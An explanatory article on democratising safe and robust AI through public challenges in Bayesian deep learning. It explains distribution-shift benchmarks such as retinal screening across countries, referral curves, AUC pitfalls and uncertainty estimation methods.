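# Democratising safe and robust AI: what it means and how it is done

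## What democratising safe and robust AI means

"Democratising safe and robust AI" means letting people outside the large AI laboratories build and check machine-learning systems that keep working when conditions change or someone attacks them, and that indicate when their predictions are uncertain. The phrase comes from the University of Oxford project *Democratising Safe and Robust AI through Public Challenges in Bayesian Deep Learning*, which ran from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2024. Bayesian deep learning is a family of methods for measuring how far to trust each of a neural network's predictions. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher, led the project as one of five new Turing AI Fellows, according to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow*. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* describes the fellowships as part of a £46 million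 programme to attract and keep AI researchers in Britain.

### A gap in expertise on both sides

Some companies and universities were already using methods for catching unreliable predictions in 2019. Gal's project started from the observation that a lack of expertise kept these methods from spreading. Practitioners (people who apply machine learning in a field such as medicine without specialising in AI safety) needed expert knowledge of AI to build the methods into their applications. AI researchers had that knowledge but knew too little about the applications to see where their methods fell short.

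The claim about researchers has decent evidence behind it. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, including Gal, 2019) compared several methods on photographs of the retina. Some methods that did well on the field's usual small test datasets did worse on the medical task than simpler alternatives. The claim about practitioners is easy to believe, because an eye doctor who knows which mistakes make patients lose their sight has no particular reason to know which of several uncertainty methods to install. But the University of Oxford gives no survey or case to support that claim.

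The project's remedy was a loop:

1. Researchers take a real application from industry, such as medical imaging, and turn it into a public challenge. This is an open competition in which anyone may submit a method, and the organisers score every entry on the same data by the same rule. The rule measures safety and robustness specifically.
2. AI researchers compete, and their entries become an open-source toolbox of tested methods.
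3. Practitioners take tools from the toolbox and build them into their own applications without first becoming experts in AI.
4. Researchers who invent a new method compare it with those in the toolbox, publish the result, and add the method for others to use or to beat.

If enough people take part, new methods keep arriving and the toolbox no longer depends on its founders.

This scheme depends mostly on the scoring rule. Filos and colleagues based theirs on what a clinic would want. The network refers to a doctor the patients for whom its predictions are least certain, and its score is its accuracy on the rest. A researcher with no expertise in eye disease can work on raising that score and, if the rule is good, will improve something that matters to a clinic. The group's code, *Bayesian Deep Learning Benchmarks*, which it no longer updates, also puts expert knowledge into the metric so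 that users don't have to supply it.

The loop is weak at step 3, where a practitioner still has to judge whether her own patients and cameras resemble the ones in the challenge. She cannot use a toolbox to make that judgement, which requires some of the expertise the toolbox was supposed to replace.

### What "robust" and "safe" refer to

A neural network is a program made of layers of small calculating units. Each unit passes a number to units in the next layer, and every connection has a strength, called its weight. The network in the retina study had about 2.5 million weights, which were set through training rather than by hand. During training, the network receives examples with known answers, in this case photographs that a specialist has already graded for disease, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report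 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, explains that in networks trained on images, the first layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into complex patterns such as faces.

After training, the network can turn a new photograph into a prediction, such as a 93% probability of disease. It returns a probability for any image of the right size, even a blurred photograph or a picture of a cat, and that probability may well be close to 0 or 100%. Gal's project took on this problem. Bayesian deep learning tackles it by treating the network's weights as uncertain and averaging the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights, instead of relying on one. Where those predictions disagree, the network has probably learned too little about that sort of image to be reliable.

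"Robust" has two senses in this field, and they call for different tests. In one, a system is robust if it keeps performing under distribution shift, when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. To test this, Filos and colleagues trained networks on one collection of retinal photographs and tested them on another from India, which involved different equipment and a different population. In the other sense, a system is robust if it withstands deliberate attack. The standard attack is an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model err. An attacker searches for a model's weak points, so a good average score on unfamiliar data is little evidence of how the model will perform in the worst case an attacker could find.

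Published research treats distribution shift and adversarial attacks as separate problems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they address into eight types, with a separate type for each of these problems. Noise and outliers in the data form another type, the most common of the eight. Oxford's description of the project does not define "robust", but the 2019 benchmark measures robustness to distribution shift and not to attacks.

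The project uses "safe" in a narrower sense than usual. Oxford describes the contribution to safety as "identifying when an AI system is guessing at random". On this reading, a network that is wrong about one patient in five can be safe if it flags those patients and a doctor sees them. A more accurate network that makes rare mistakes without warning is less safe.

Others use "safe" more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups: malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, which range from everyday unreliability to loss of human control; and systemic risks, such as disruption to the labour market. The project's sense of "safe" covers little beyond unreliability. Safety in this sense does not prevent misuse, because a model can be certain and correct while helping someone write malware.

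Some definitions centre on catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites an influential one, from researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, that stresses "long-term and long-tail risks". The paper itself argues against sharply separating catastrophic risks from others. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also want a broad definition, and worry that a narrow one drives away people who work on present-day failures. Their review found a great deal of such work, but it can't establish how the whole field divides because it leaves out the online forums and most of the preprints where researchers discuss existential risk. They also searched for papers containing the word "robust", which may partly explain why noise and outliers ranked first.

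Gal works at both ends of this range, since he is also Research Director of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose concerns include misuse and advanced AI.

### Four meanings of "democratisation"

"Democratising" is harder to define than "safe and robust". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) looked at how AI companies and commentators use the word and found four meanings.

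Democratising the *use* of AI means making it easier for many people to use, for example by lowering prices or designing simpler interfaces. Democratising *development* means helping more people take part in designing and building AI. Advocates hope this will speed up innovation, create products that suit people the big laboratories overlook, and let outsiders catch flaws a company would miss. Democratising *profits* means spreading the wealth that AI creates. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind a company to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a set share of world output, such as 1%. Democratising *governance* means giving a wider community influence over whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared. Ways to do this include elections, regulation and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

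Gal's project belongs mainly under development. Outsiders submit methods, researchers check one another's work in the open, and practitioners get components they could not have built. It also falls partly under use, although a hospital that installs an uncertainty tool is really building its own system. The plan does not address profits, or governance in any strong sense. Anyone may enter a challenge, but the metrics come from applications in industry, and the plan gives patients and the public no say in which failures count.

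Seger and colleagues would say that the lack of governance can matter a lot, because they deny that access is good in itself. As they see it, the first three kinds of democratisation all make something more accessible, which can do harm as well as good. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain from having it, and it can also help someone find new toxins for chemical weapons. Society could restrict the tool and still distribute the medicines widely. Whether access is desirable therefore depends on the interests and values of the people it affects, and democratic governance is the way to find out what those are. If a fair process decided to restrict a technology, that decision should take precedence over wider use or development.

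The argument moves rather quickly from people's interests to what a democratic process decides. People can vote for something that turns out badly for them, and someone who cares mainly about outcomes might judge access by its results, whatever an assembly had decided. But the negative point still holds, because on either view somebody has to show that a given kind of access does more good than harm.

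For the tools in Gal's project, that is usually not hard to show. A criminal would probably gain little from a network that flags when a doctor is needed. The more realistic danger is that a clinic will rely on a well-tested tool under conditions the tests never covered. Tools for testing resistance to attack are more of a concern, because a program that finds adversarial examples is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

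### Democratisation or access

Seger and colleagues end by calling "AI democratisation" a mostly unfortunate term and suggest "broad accessibility" for anyone who just means making things available. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this complaint in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* by searching papers from the main machine learning and language processing venues, up to November 2023, for words containing "democra". After discarding irrelevant hits, such as the names of political parties, they had 916 sentences from 506 papers.

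Of the 506 papers, 213 were about democratisation. For each of these, the team looked at what was being democratised, by what means and to what end. They found that 59% did not mention what would bring democratisation about, and 75% did not mention a goal. The causes mentioned were mostly savings in compute (processor time), money or working time, and the usual goals were access and use without expertise. Papers that mentioned democracy in other connections had little in common with these, and tended to associate democracy with deliberation, debate and collective decisions.

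The percentages need some care because one person coded the causes and goals, working from single sentences. A paper that explained its means a paragraph later would count as having named none. Aware of this problem, the team read 30 of the papers closely. None of the 30 papers discussed what was being democratised or included a plan for doing it, which suggests that the coding did not much exaggerate how often papers left out the means.

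Subramonian and colleagues conclude that "democratization" is a misnomer for "access". They object that democracy implies people have power over the things that govern them, so a laboratory that claims to democratise AI when it has only made a model cheaper to run takes credit for public control that nobody has gained. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) more bluntly describes the term as an economic agenda in which businesses get broad access to a technology that its owner still controls. On this account, democratisation might be possible for small, specialised systems, but it is an illusion for large language models because building them takes enormous resources.

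"Illusion" may be too strong a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers with modest resources training capable models on the outputs of stronger ones, in some cases with as few as 1,000 examples. They still depend on someone else's stronger model, but less than before.

There is a case for keeping the word "democratising", at least for Gal's project. Unlike most of the 213 papers, the project specifies what is to be democratised (tools for safe and robust AI), how (through public challenges that fill an open toolbox) and to what end (use by practitioners without expert knowledge of AI). People can also add to the toolbox as well as take from it, which goes beyond access in the ordinary sense. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) includes the same idea in an explicit definition, which covers open participation, knowledge sharing and ease of use.

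A better argument is about power, and Subramonian and colleagues supply part of it themselves by citing the historian Lewis Mumford, who in 1964 distinguished technologies that spread power from those that concentrate it. A hospital that can only buy a diagnostic system has to accept the seller's account of how well it works. If the hospital can test the system on its own patients, it can reject the system based on evidence. This shifts a small but real amount of power from the seller to the hospital, though it falls well short of public control because the patients still have no vote.

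On balance, "access" is a more accurate word for most of what AI researchers call democratisation. In Gal's project, democratisation is best read as access to the means of building and checking safe and robust AI, and this is the sense of the word worth keeping. Shared decision-making is different and should be called democratic governance. The term is still ambiguous. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) finds it attached to many ideas with possibly conflicting goals, and deals only with governance.

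### Four barriers

If democratisation is wider access to these means, it helps to know what keeps people out. The 2019 project named a lack of expertise. Seger and colleagues discuss several other obstacles in their survey of ways to open up development, and most of them are a lack of compute, data or access to models.

*Expertise* covers choosing a method, running it and interpreting its results. Training courses can supply it. Ready-made tools can partly replace it, but Seger and colleagues note a concern that programmers who rely on AI assistants write less secure code and feel more confident about it.

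*Compute* is the processor time needed to train, run or test a model. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Safety methods require additional compute, even at the scale of a single clinic. One of the most dependable ways to measure uncertainty is to train several networks separately and compare their answers, but training five networks takes five times as much compute as training one. Gal has since joined the SOFAIR Lab as an academic partner, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. The lab plans to build open-source AI for widely accessible hardware, and it identifies poor awareness of uncertainty as a failing of current systems.

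*Data* is a barrier to both training a model and testing it. The retina benchmark used 35,126 training photographs, each graded by a specialist, and few clinics could assemble such a collection. Checking for distribution shift required a second collection from somewhere else.

*Access to models* matters most to people who build on systems that they did not train. Anyone can download an open-weight model, inspect its weights and modify it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can only send it questions and read the answers. They therefore cannot use methods that average over many settings of the weights, however much skill, compute or data they have. Their remaining options are to compare the model's answers with one another or to put a separate check around the model.

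## Testing a system on the conditions it will meet in use

Developers usually test a machine-learning system by collecting one dataset, training on most of it and testing on the rest. Both parts come from the same places, instruments and months, so a high score is weak evidence of how the system will perform elsewhere. A clinic that installs a network trained on another country's patients needs a harder test, and the public challenges in Gal's project depend on such tests being designed well.

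### Turning an application into a test

The designer first finds test data that differ from the training data in the way that data in the real application will. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tested networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. The networks were trained on photographs from the United States and tested on photographs from India. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) built tests using data from the services of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Its weather models were trained on data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and tested on data from snowy and polar climates between May and July. Its traffic models were trained on data from dry days in Moscow and tested on data from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

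Each of these tests changes several things at once. This is realistic, since a hospital in another country has different patients and different cameras, but nobody can tell from the score alone which change made the system perform worse.

The designer also has to define the decision the system supports. The retinal photographs have grades from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), but a screening clinic mainly needs to know whether a patient should see an eye specialist. International guidelines set the threshold for referral at moderate disease (grade 2). Band and colleagues therefore turned the five grades into a yes-or-no question, as Filos and colleagues had done in 2019. In what follows, "diseased" means grade 2 or worse, and "healthy" includes mild disease (grade 1).

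In selective prediction, which the 2019 benchmark uses, a person decides the cases that the network should not. If a doctor is going to read the doubtful photographs anyway, it makes little sense to penalise the network for them, and the score should measure the network and the doctor together. From here on, "referral" means passing a photograph to a doctor because the network is uncertain, whether or not the eye looks diseased.

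### The referral curve

To decide which photographs to refer, the clinic needs a number for the network's uncertainty about each one. Both retina benchmarks use entropy. If the network gives a probability *p* of disease, the entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy is 1 when the predicted probability *p* is 50% and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 100%. A prediction of 93% has an entropy of 0.37, and one of 99% has 0.08. The Bayesian methods average the probability over several settings of the weights before calculating the entropy. If half the settings give 95% and half give 5%, each setting is confident, but the average is 50% and the entropy is at its maximum.

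The test then runs as follows:

1. Run the network on every test case and record its prediction and its entropy.
2. Sort the cases from most to least uncertain.
3. Choose a referral rate, such as 10%, and hand that share of cases, from the top of the list, to the doctor.
4. Score the network on the cases that remain.
5. Repeat with other referral rates and plot the score against the rate.

The curve climbs if the network's mistakes are mostly among its uncertain predictions. If the clinic referred cases at random, the curve would be flat on average, so that is the natural baseline.

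Accuracy and AUC are common scores in step 4. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. AUC is the chance that the network assigns a higher probability of disease to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing results in an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking results in 100%.

A clinic that wants 95% accuracy can use the curve to find the lowest referral rate that achieves it, and so estimate its doctors' workload. If its doctors can read only 20% of the photographs, the clinic can instead look up the accuracy at that referral rate. Both uses assume that the clinic's patients resemble the test cases.

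The test sorts a whole batch of cases, but patients arrive one at a time, so a clinic must fix an entropy cut-off in advance. The referral curve does not test whether that cut-off will still work with a new camera, which could raise or lower all the entropies and cause the clinic to refer far more or far fewer patients than planned.

### Judging robustness and uncertainty together

Malinin and colleagues use the error-retention curve, which is similar to the referral curve. It replaces the model's predictions on referred cases with the correct answers and averages the error over the whole test set, whereas the referral curve leaves those cases out. Suppose a network decides 500 of 1,000 cases and gets 13 wrong. The referral curve shows an error rate of 2.6% at that point, and the error-retention curve shows 1.3%. The area under the error-retention curve combines the model's accuracy and the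 quality of its uncertainty estimates in one figure, and lower is better. A designer can reduce it by getting the model to make fewer mistakes or to assign high uncertainty to the ones it makes.

Researchers had usually scored robustness and uncertainty separately. They measured robustness by how far performance dropped on shifted data, and uncertainty by how well it separated shifted cases from familiar ones. But a network doesn't always get shifted cases wrong. It may read a photograph from an unfamiliar camera correctly, in which case its uncertainty should be low, and it may fail on a rare form of the disease from its own hospital. If a test rewards the network for flagging every photograph from an unfamiliar camera, doctors will have to review many that the network could have read correctly.

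The weather data give this argument some support. When the task was to predict the type of precipitation, measures of epistemic uncertainty, which reflects what a model has not learned, were much better at detecting shifted cases than the model's plain confidence (an AUC of about 84%, against 66%). Plain confidence was better at detecting mistakes, but only by about a point on the scale Malinin and colleagues used. The traffic data give stronger support. One of their two models for predicting where vehicles would go made clearly smaller errors on the team's main measure (56.7 against 65.2), but it had a worse area under the error-retention curve (15.2 against 10.6) because its uncertainty was a poorer guide to its errors. Someone who looked only at prediction error would have picked the wrong model for a car that can ask a human operator for help.

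When most errors are about the same size, the area under the first curve mainly reflects the model's accuracy and barely reflects the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Malinin and colleagues therefore add a second curve. They set a limit on acceptable error, such as one degree for a temperature forecast, and measure how well low uncertainty identifies the acceptable predictions. The score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of retained predictions that are acceptable and *R* is the share of all acceptable predictions that the model retains.

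Neither curve accounts for the doctor's mistakes. In the example above, the doctor receives the 500 hardest cases. If she misreads 5% of them, she adds 25 mistakes to the network's 13. The "correct" answers are human graders' judgements, and Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of the retinal grades are wrong.

### What small datasets had hidden

Before the retina benchmarks, researchers mostly compared uncertainty methods on the UCI datasets, which are small tables on subjects such as house prices and the strength of concrete. The tables have between 4 and 16 inputs per row, and researchers typically used networks with a single layer of 50 units. Each photograph in the 2019 retina benchmark consists of nearly 800,000 numbers.

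Filos and colleagues found that a better measure of uncertainty made referral much more useful on this larger problem. They compared an ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off and averages the answers. Both methods used the same trained networks and differed only in how they got an answer from them. Before referral, their AUCs were almost the same, at 82.0% for the ordinary network and 82.1% for Monte Carlo dropout. With half the cases referred, the ordinary network reached 84.9% and Monte Carlo dropout 87.8%. The gap in accuracy was wider, at 86.1% against 91.3%.

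The paper's claim that small datasets had misled the field rests on a 2016 comparison in which Bui and colleagues averaged the UCI rankings from several papers. Mean-field variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight, had an average rank of 7.5, and Monte Carlo dropout came second to last with 12.1. The order reversed on the retinal photographs, where Monte Carlo dropout was 91.3% accurate and variational inference 88.1% with half the cases referred.

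This evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The AUCs of the two methods (87.8% and 86.6%) are within each other's margins of error, so the reversal depends mostly on accuracy. Another problem is that Filos and colleagues print a table of UCI results from other papers in which variational inference has the worst log-likelihood, a standard score for predicted probabilities, on seven of the nine datasets. That agrees with the retina ranking, so the reversal may be partly due to how researchers ran the methods in the older papers, rather than to the datasets.

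The published ranking would have misled a practitioner either way. It also didn't show whether the methods could scale. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, another method that ranked near the top among neural networks in 2016, requires too much computation to run on the retinal photographs.

### From American to Indian patients

The 2022 benchmark by Band and colleagues, RETINA, uses a network about ten times the size of the 2019 benchmark's and covers a wider range of methods. In its "country shift" task, the team trained networks on 35,126 American photographs and tested them on 42,670 other American photographs and 2,929 noisier ones from India.

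The results are easier to judge as numbers of patients. Suppose a clinic takes one photograph of each of 1,000 patients, and the doctor makes no mistakes on the half she receives. Using the accuracy figures from RETINA, the network would make about this many mistakes:

| Method and test data | No referral | Random half referred | Most uncertain half referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, US | 91 | 46 | 13 |
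| Monte Carlo dropout, India | 132 | 66 | 60 |
| Variational inference, three networks, US | 122 | 61 | 23 |
| Variational inference, three networks, India | 130 | 65 | 32 |

Monte Carlo dropout performs very well on American patients. Without referral, it is 90.9% accurate, which means 91 mistakes in 1,000 patients. When half the patients are referred to a doctor, it is 97.4% accurate on the other 500, which means 13 mistakes. The doctor reads half the photographs and catches 86% of the mistakes.

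The network makes 132 mistakes on 1,000 Indian patients. Using an elaborate measure of uncertainty to choose half of them for referral to a doctor leaves 60 mistakes, only six fewer than choosing half at random. The advantage over random referral is still small at a referral rate of 70%, when the network makes about 35 mistakes on the remaining 300 patients instead of 40.

A group of three networks trained with variational inference did worse than Monte Carlo dropout on American data but much better on Indian data, where it left 32 mistakes undetected. A developer who had only American photographs would have chosen Monte Carlo dropout, and an Indian clinic would have ended up with nearly twice as many undetected mistakes.

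Band and colleagues conclude from AUC that, on the Indian data, referring cases by most methods' uncertainty worked no better than referring them at random. This is too harsh if the measure is accuracy, on which the results are much better. The accuracy of a deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, rose from 87.5% to 92.4% with half the cases referred.

### How a good AUC can mislead

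Before any referral, Monte Carlo dropout had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs (94.0%) than on the American ones (91.4%). Britain's National Health Service requires an automated system to detect at least 85% of diseased eyes and clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Essentially all the methods met this standard on the Indian data, but only the versions of Monte Carlo dropout met it on the American data. A practitioner who checked only these figures would have concluded that the system was ready for India.

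With half the cases referred, the AUC on Indian data dropped to 87.4%, and with 70% referred it was 65.3%. On American data it rose to 97.4%. The AUC before referral measures only how well a network ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, but referral depends entirely on whether the network's mistakes are among its uncertain predictions.

An invented example shows how the AUC could fall to 65.3% while accuracy on the same patients stayed at 88.2%. Suppose the network keeps 300 patients, of whom 250 are healthy and 50 diseased. It gives 15 of the diseased patients a probability of disease near 100%, and gives the other 35 the same probability, near 0, as all the healthy ones. It classifies 265 of the 300 patients correctly, or 88%. But AUC counts a tie between a diseased patient and a healthy one as half a success, so the 35 missed patients lower it to 65%.

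That network would be dangerous because its confident errors would send home 35 people who need treatment. A network that instead confidently labels a few healthy eyes as diseased would have the same accuracy and AUC, but its errors would mostly waste appointments. Anyone who runs a test like this for a clinic ought to count missed disease and false alarms separately among the patients the network keeps.

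A small dip in AUC at high referral rates is less worrying. Once a network has referred its doubtful cases, it must start referring cases on which it is confident and right, which can lower the score on those that remain. In Band and colleagues' tests, the AUC of variational inference on the Indian data rose from 91.4% to 93.8% with half the cases referred, then slipped to 93.0%. This effect does not easily explain a fall to 65.3% by a method that improved on American data at the same referral rate.

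### The effect of class balance

Accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of patients who have the disease. Only 19.2% of the American test photographs show a diseased eye, so a program that called every eye healthy would be 80.8% accurate but miss every diseased eye. Its AUC would be only 50%, because giving every eye the same answer does not rank diseased eyes above healthy ones. This is the main reason for reporting AUC. In principle, a change in the proportion of diseased eyes does not affect AUC, as long as the mix of cases within the diseased and healthy groups stays the same.

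Referral complicates this because it changes the proportion of patients with disease among those not referred. If diseased eyes are harder to read, the doctor gets most of them, and the eyes left for the network are nearly all healthy. The network's accuracy can then rise even if it is no better at finding disease, while its AUC depends on the few diseased eyes that remain.

To test whether the mix of grades explained the Indian result, Band and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from the Indian photographs, with the five grades in the same proportions as in the American data. The AUC before referral got even better. The referral curves improved slightly but were still far worse than the American ones at high referral rates. The proportions of the grades were therefore not the main cause, which leaves cameras, patients and image quality as possible causes.

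### How far the Indian result generalises

The 2019 benchmark used the same Indian collection and found nearly the opposite. Filos and colleagues report that, before referral, Monte Carlo dropout had a lower AUC on Indian photographs (74.0%) than on American ones (82.1%), but that referring half the Indian cases raised it to 79.9%. The two studies used different networks and prepared the images differently, so it is not clear which difference matters. But the failure in RETINA evidently depends on the particular combination of network, image processing and data, and does not show that uncertainty estimates from a model trained on American photographs never work on Indian ones.

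Image processing alone can make a large difference to performance. RETINA smoothed its photographs the same way as the winner of an earlier retinopathy competition. When Band and colleagues weakened the smoothing somewhat, the AUC of a deep ensemble on Indian data at 70% referral rose from 67.4% to 82.2%. A practitioner could easily treat this setting as a technical detail and never test it.

A small local sample can recover some of the performance a system loses in a new setting. The team trained at least 32 versions of each method on American data only, then chose among them using 733 Indian photographs they had set aside, together with American ones. For Monte Carlo dropout, the average AUC across all referral rates rose from 79.7% to 86.1% on the Indian test and fell only slightly, from 94.7% to 94.4%, on the American one. Radial variational inference rose from 77.7% to 91.7% in India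 but lost almost six points in the United States. The deep ensemble did not improve.

This is probably the benchmark's most practical finding for clinics, because many of them could collect several hundred graded photographs. The method still requires enough computing power to train dozens of versions, so it reduces the need for data more than the need for computing power. Testing takes much less computing power than training, since an ordinary graphics card with more than 6 gigabytes of memory can run RETINA's trained networks.

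### Disease more severe than any in training

RETINA's other task, "severity shift", keeps the country the same and changes the severity of the disease. Advanced retinopathy is rare, so a network's training data may include hardly any of it. Band and colleagues removed all photographs of grades 3 and 4 from training, leaving 33,545, and tested on 3,524 photographs of those grades.

This test contains only diseased eyes, so AUC, which compares their ranking with that of healthy eyes, is undefined, and accuracy is the share of severe cases that the network detects. A program that called every eye diseased would score 100%, so the result should be read alongside accuracy on ordinary cases, which was 90.5% for Monte Carlo dropout and 87.9% for the ordinary network.

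Out of 1,000 patients with severe disease, the ordinary network would miss about 256 and Monte Carlo dropout about 136. If each referred the half of cases it was least certain about, the ordinary network would miss 34 and Monte Carlo dropout only two or three. Referral works as intended here. Severe disease often looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, which may be why this shift is easier to handle than a new country with new cameras.

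Most of the variational Bayesian methods, though, detected fewer severe cases than the ordinary network. The radial version found only 52% of severe cases without referral and 59% when half the photographs were referred to a doctor. The ordinary network and two of the variational methods also gave low uncertainty to many of the severe cases they got wrong. Those are the worst mistakes for this kind of system, because no doctor sees the photograph.

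### The same problem outside eye clinics

The weather task in Shifts confirms that a shift in conditions can also greatly reduce accuracy on data other than images. The main model was an ensemble of ten sets of decision trees. Its typical temperature error was 1.52°C in familiar climates and seasons and 2.37°C in shifted ones. Its accuracy in predicting the type of precipitation fell from 68.2% to 46.7%. The mix of precipitation types also differed between the two sets of data. Always guessing the most common type would have been right 37.9% of the time on the familiar data and 30.0% on the shifted data, so the model's advantage over that guess shrank from about 30 points to 17.

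Averaging ten models improved the uncertainty estimates more than the forecasts. Over the whole test, it lowered the typical temperature error by about 7% compared with a single model, from 2.16°C to 2.00°C, while the area under the error-retention curve fell by 42%. If the test had measured only the forecasts, the improvement would have seemed small for ten times the training.

Translation systems trained on news and parliamentary text also did worse on Reddit posts, with their slang and missing punctuation. Translating from English into Russian, the systems scored 30.1 on news and 21.5 on Reddit posts on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

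*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added two tasks to the dataset, estimating the power consumption of cargo ships and marking brain lesions caused by multiple sclerosis. For the lesion task, models were trained on 33 scans from three French cities and one Dutch city, and the final test used scans from Lausanne, Switzerland. The usual score measures how well a model's outline of the lesions overlaps with an expert's. It tends to be higher for patients with more diseased tissue, so any model would score higher at a hospital with sicker patients. The team used a version that corrects for this. The Lausanne scans are private, but outsiders can submit a program and get back a score, so a small group can test on a hospital's data without holding it.

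The models' corrected scores fell by more than ten points at a new location. A newer type of network, based on the transformer design that also underlies language models, scored about two points higher than the older type throughout, but its score fell by about as much at the new location. This is some reason to doubt that better networks alone will solve the problem, although it is a single comparison from 2022. The retina, weather and lesion tests all used archived data, and none followed a referral system in a working clinic, where the doctor may be tired or may trust the network too much to look closely at what it sends her.

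## Making a model show when it is unsure

Measuring uncertainty by the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction takes almost no extra computation, but it misses cases where the network is confidently wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys more than thirty methods meant to improve on it. Some adjust a single number in a finished network, while others require training several networks from scratch. The methods that need little computation matter most to outsiders, many of whom start with a network that somebody else trained.

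### Ambiguous data and gaps in knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from ambiguous data, such as a blurred photograph or an eye on the border between two grades. More training photographs of the same sort would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and more training data can reduce it.

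To separate the two, a practitioner needs several predictions for the same case, either from several networks or from several plausible settings of one network's weights. Call the predictions *p*₁ to *p*ₘ and their average *p̄*. The entropy of the average then splits into an aleatoric part *A* and an epistemic part *E*:

H(*p̄*) = *A* + *E*

*A* = [H(*p*₁) + … + H(*p*ₘ)] / *m*

*E* = H(*p̄*) − *A*

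Once the weights are fixed, any remaining uncertainty must come from the data, and *A* is the average of that uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that *E* is how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Statisticians call *E* the mutual information between the answer and the weights.

H is the same entropy as in the referral test, except that researchers in this area often use natural logarithms. The unit is then the nat, and the maximum for a yes-or-no question is 0.693 nats instead of 1 bit. Here are three sets of predictions that all average 50%:

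| Three models' predictions | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the models all predict 0.5, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the middle row, the predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 each have an entropy of 0.056, and the prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693. These average 0.27, which leaves 0.42 of the total uncertainty as epistemic. The predictions conflict, so at least some of the models have learned the wrong thing about this kind of case.

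A clinic that only wants to know whom to refer can use the total uncertainty, because a doctor should see both patients. Splitting the uncertainty helps in deciding what to do next, since a sharper photograph might resolve the first case and more training data the second. The split also helps detect unfamiliar data, as the weather test in Shifts showed.

The bottom row shows a weakness of the formula. One model puts the chance of disease above even and another puts it below, but because neither is confident, the formula attributes nearly all the uncertainty to the data. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) accepts the mathematics but argues that neither part, nor their sum, is a suitable measure of predictive uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg add that which label applies depends on the model and its inputs. If a second photograph from another angle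 would reveal the disease, the ambiguity comes from using only one photograph, not from the eye itself. It seems best to treat the two parts as useful scores and check on real cases whether they help find mistakes or unfamiliar data, without relying much on their names.

### Six methods, step by step

*Temperature scaling* is the cheapest. A network's last layer produces a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities are calibrated if, among all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% turn out to be right. Many networks are overconfident, and temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by one number, the temperature *T*:

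1. Set aside labelled cases that the network did not train on.
2. Run the network on them and record the logits.
3. Find the *T* that minimises the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the network gives to the correct answer after the division.
4. Divide the logits by the same *T* for every future case.

For a yes-or-no question, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)), where *z* is the difference between the two logits and *T* is the temperature. If *z* is 2.59, the predicted probability of disease is 93% at a temperature of 1 and 78% at a temperature of 2. The predicted answer stays the same, because dividing both logits by a positive number doesn't change which is larger.

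Temperature scaling also doesn't change which patients are the most uncertain. On a yes-or-no question, a temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50% but keeps them in the same order, so a clinic that refers the most uncertain 20% will refer the same people as before. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) makes this point about rankings in general, though with more than two possible answers the order can change slightly. Temperature scaling is useful when the clinic needs the probabilities themselves to be right, for example because it refers everyone whose prediction has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

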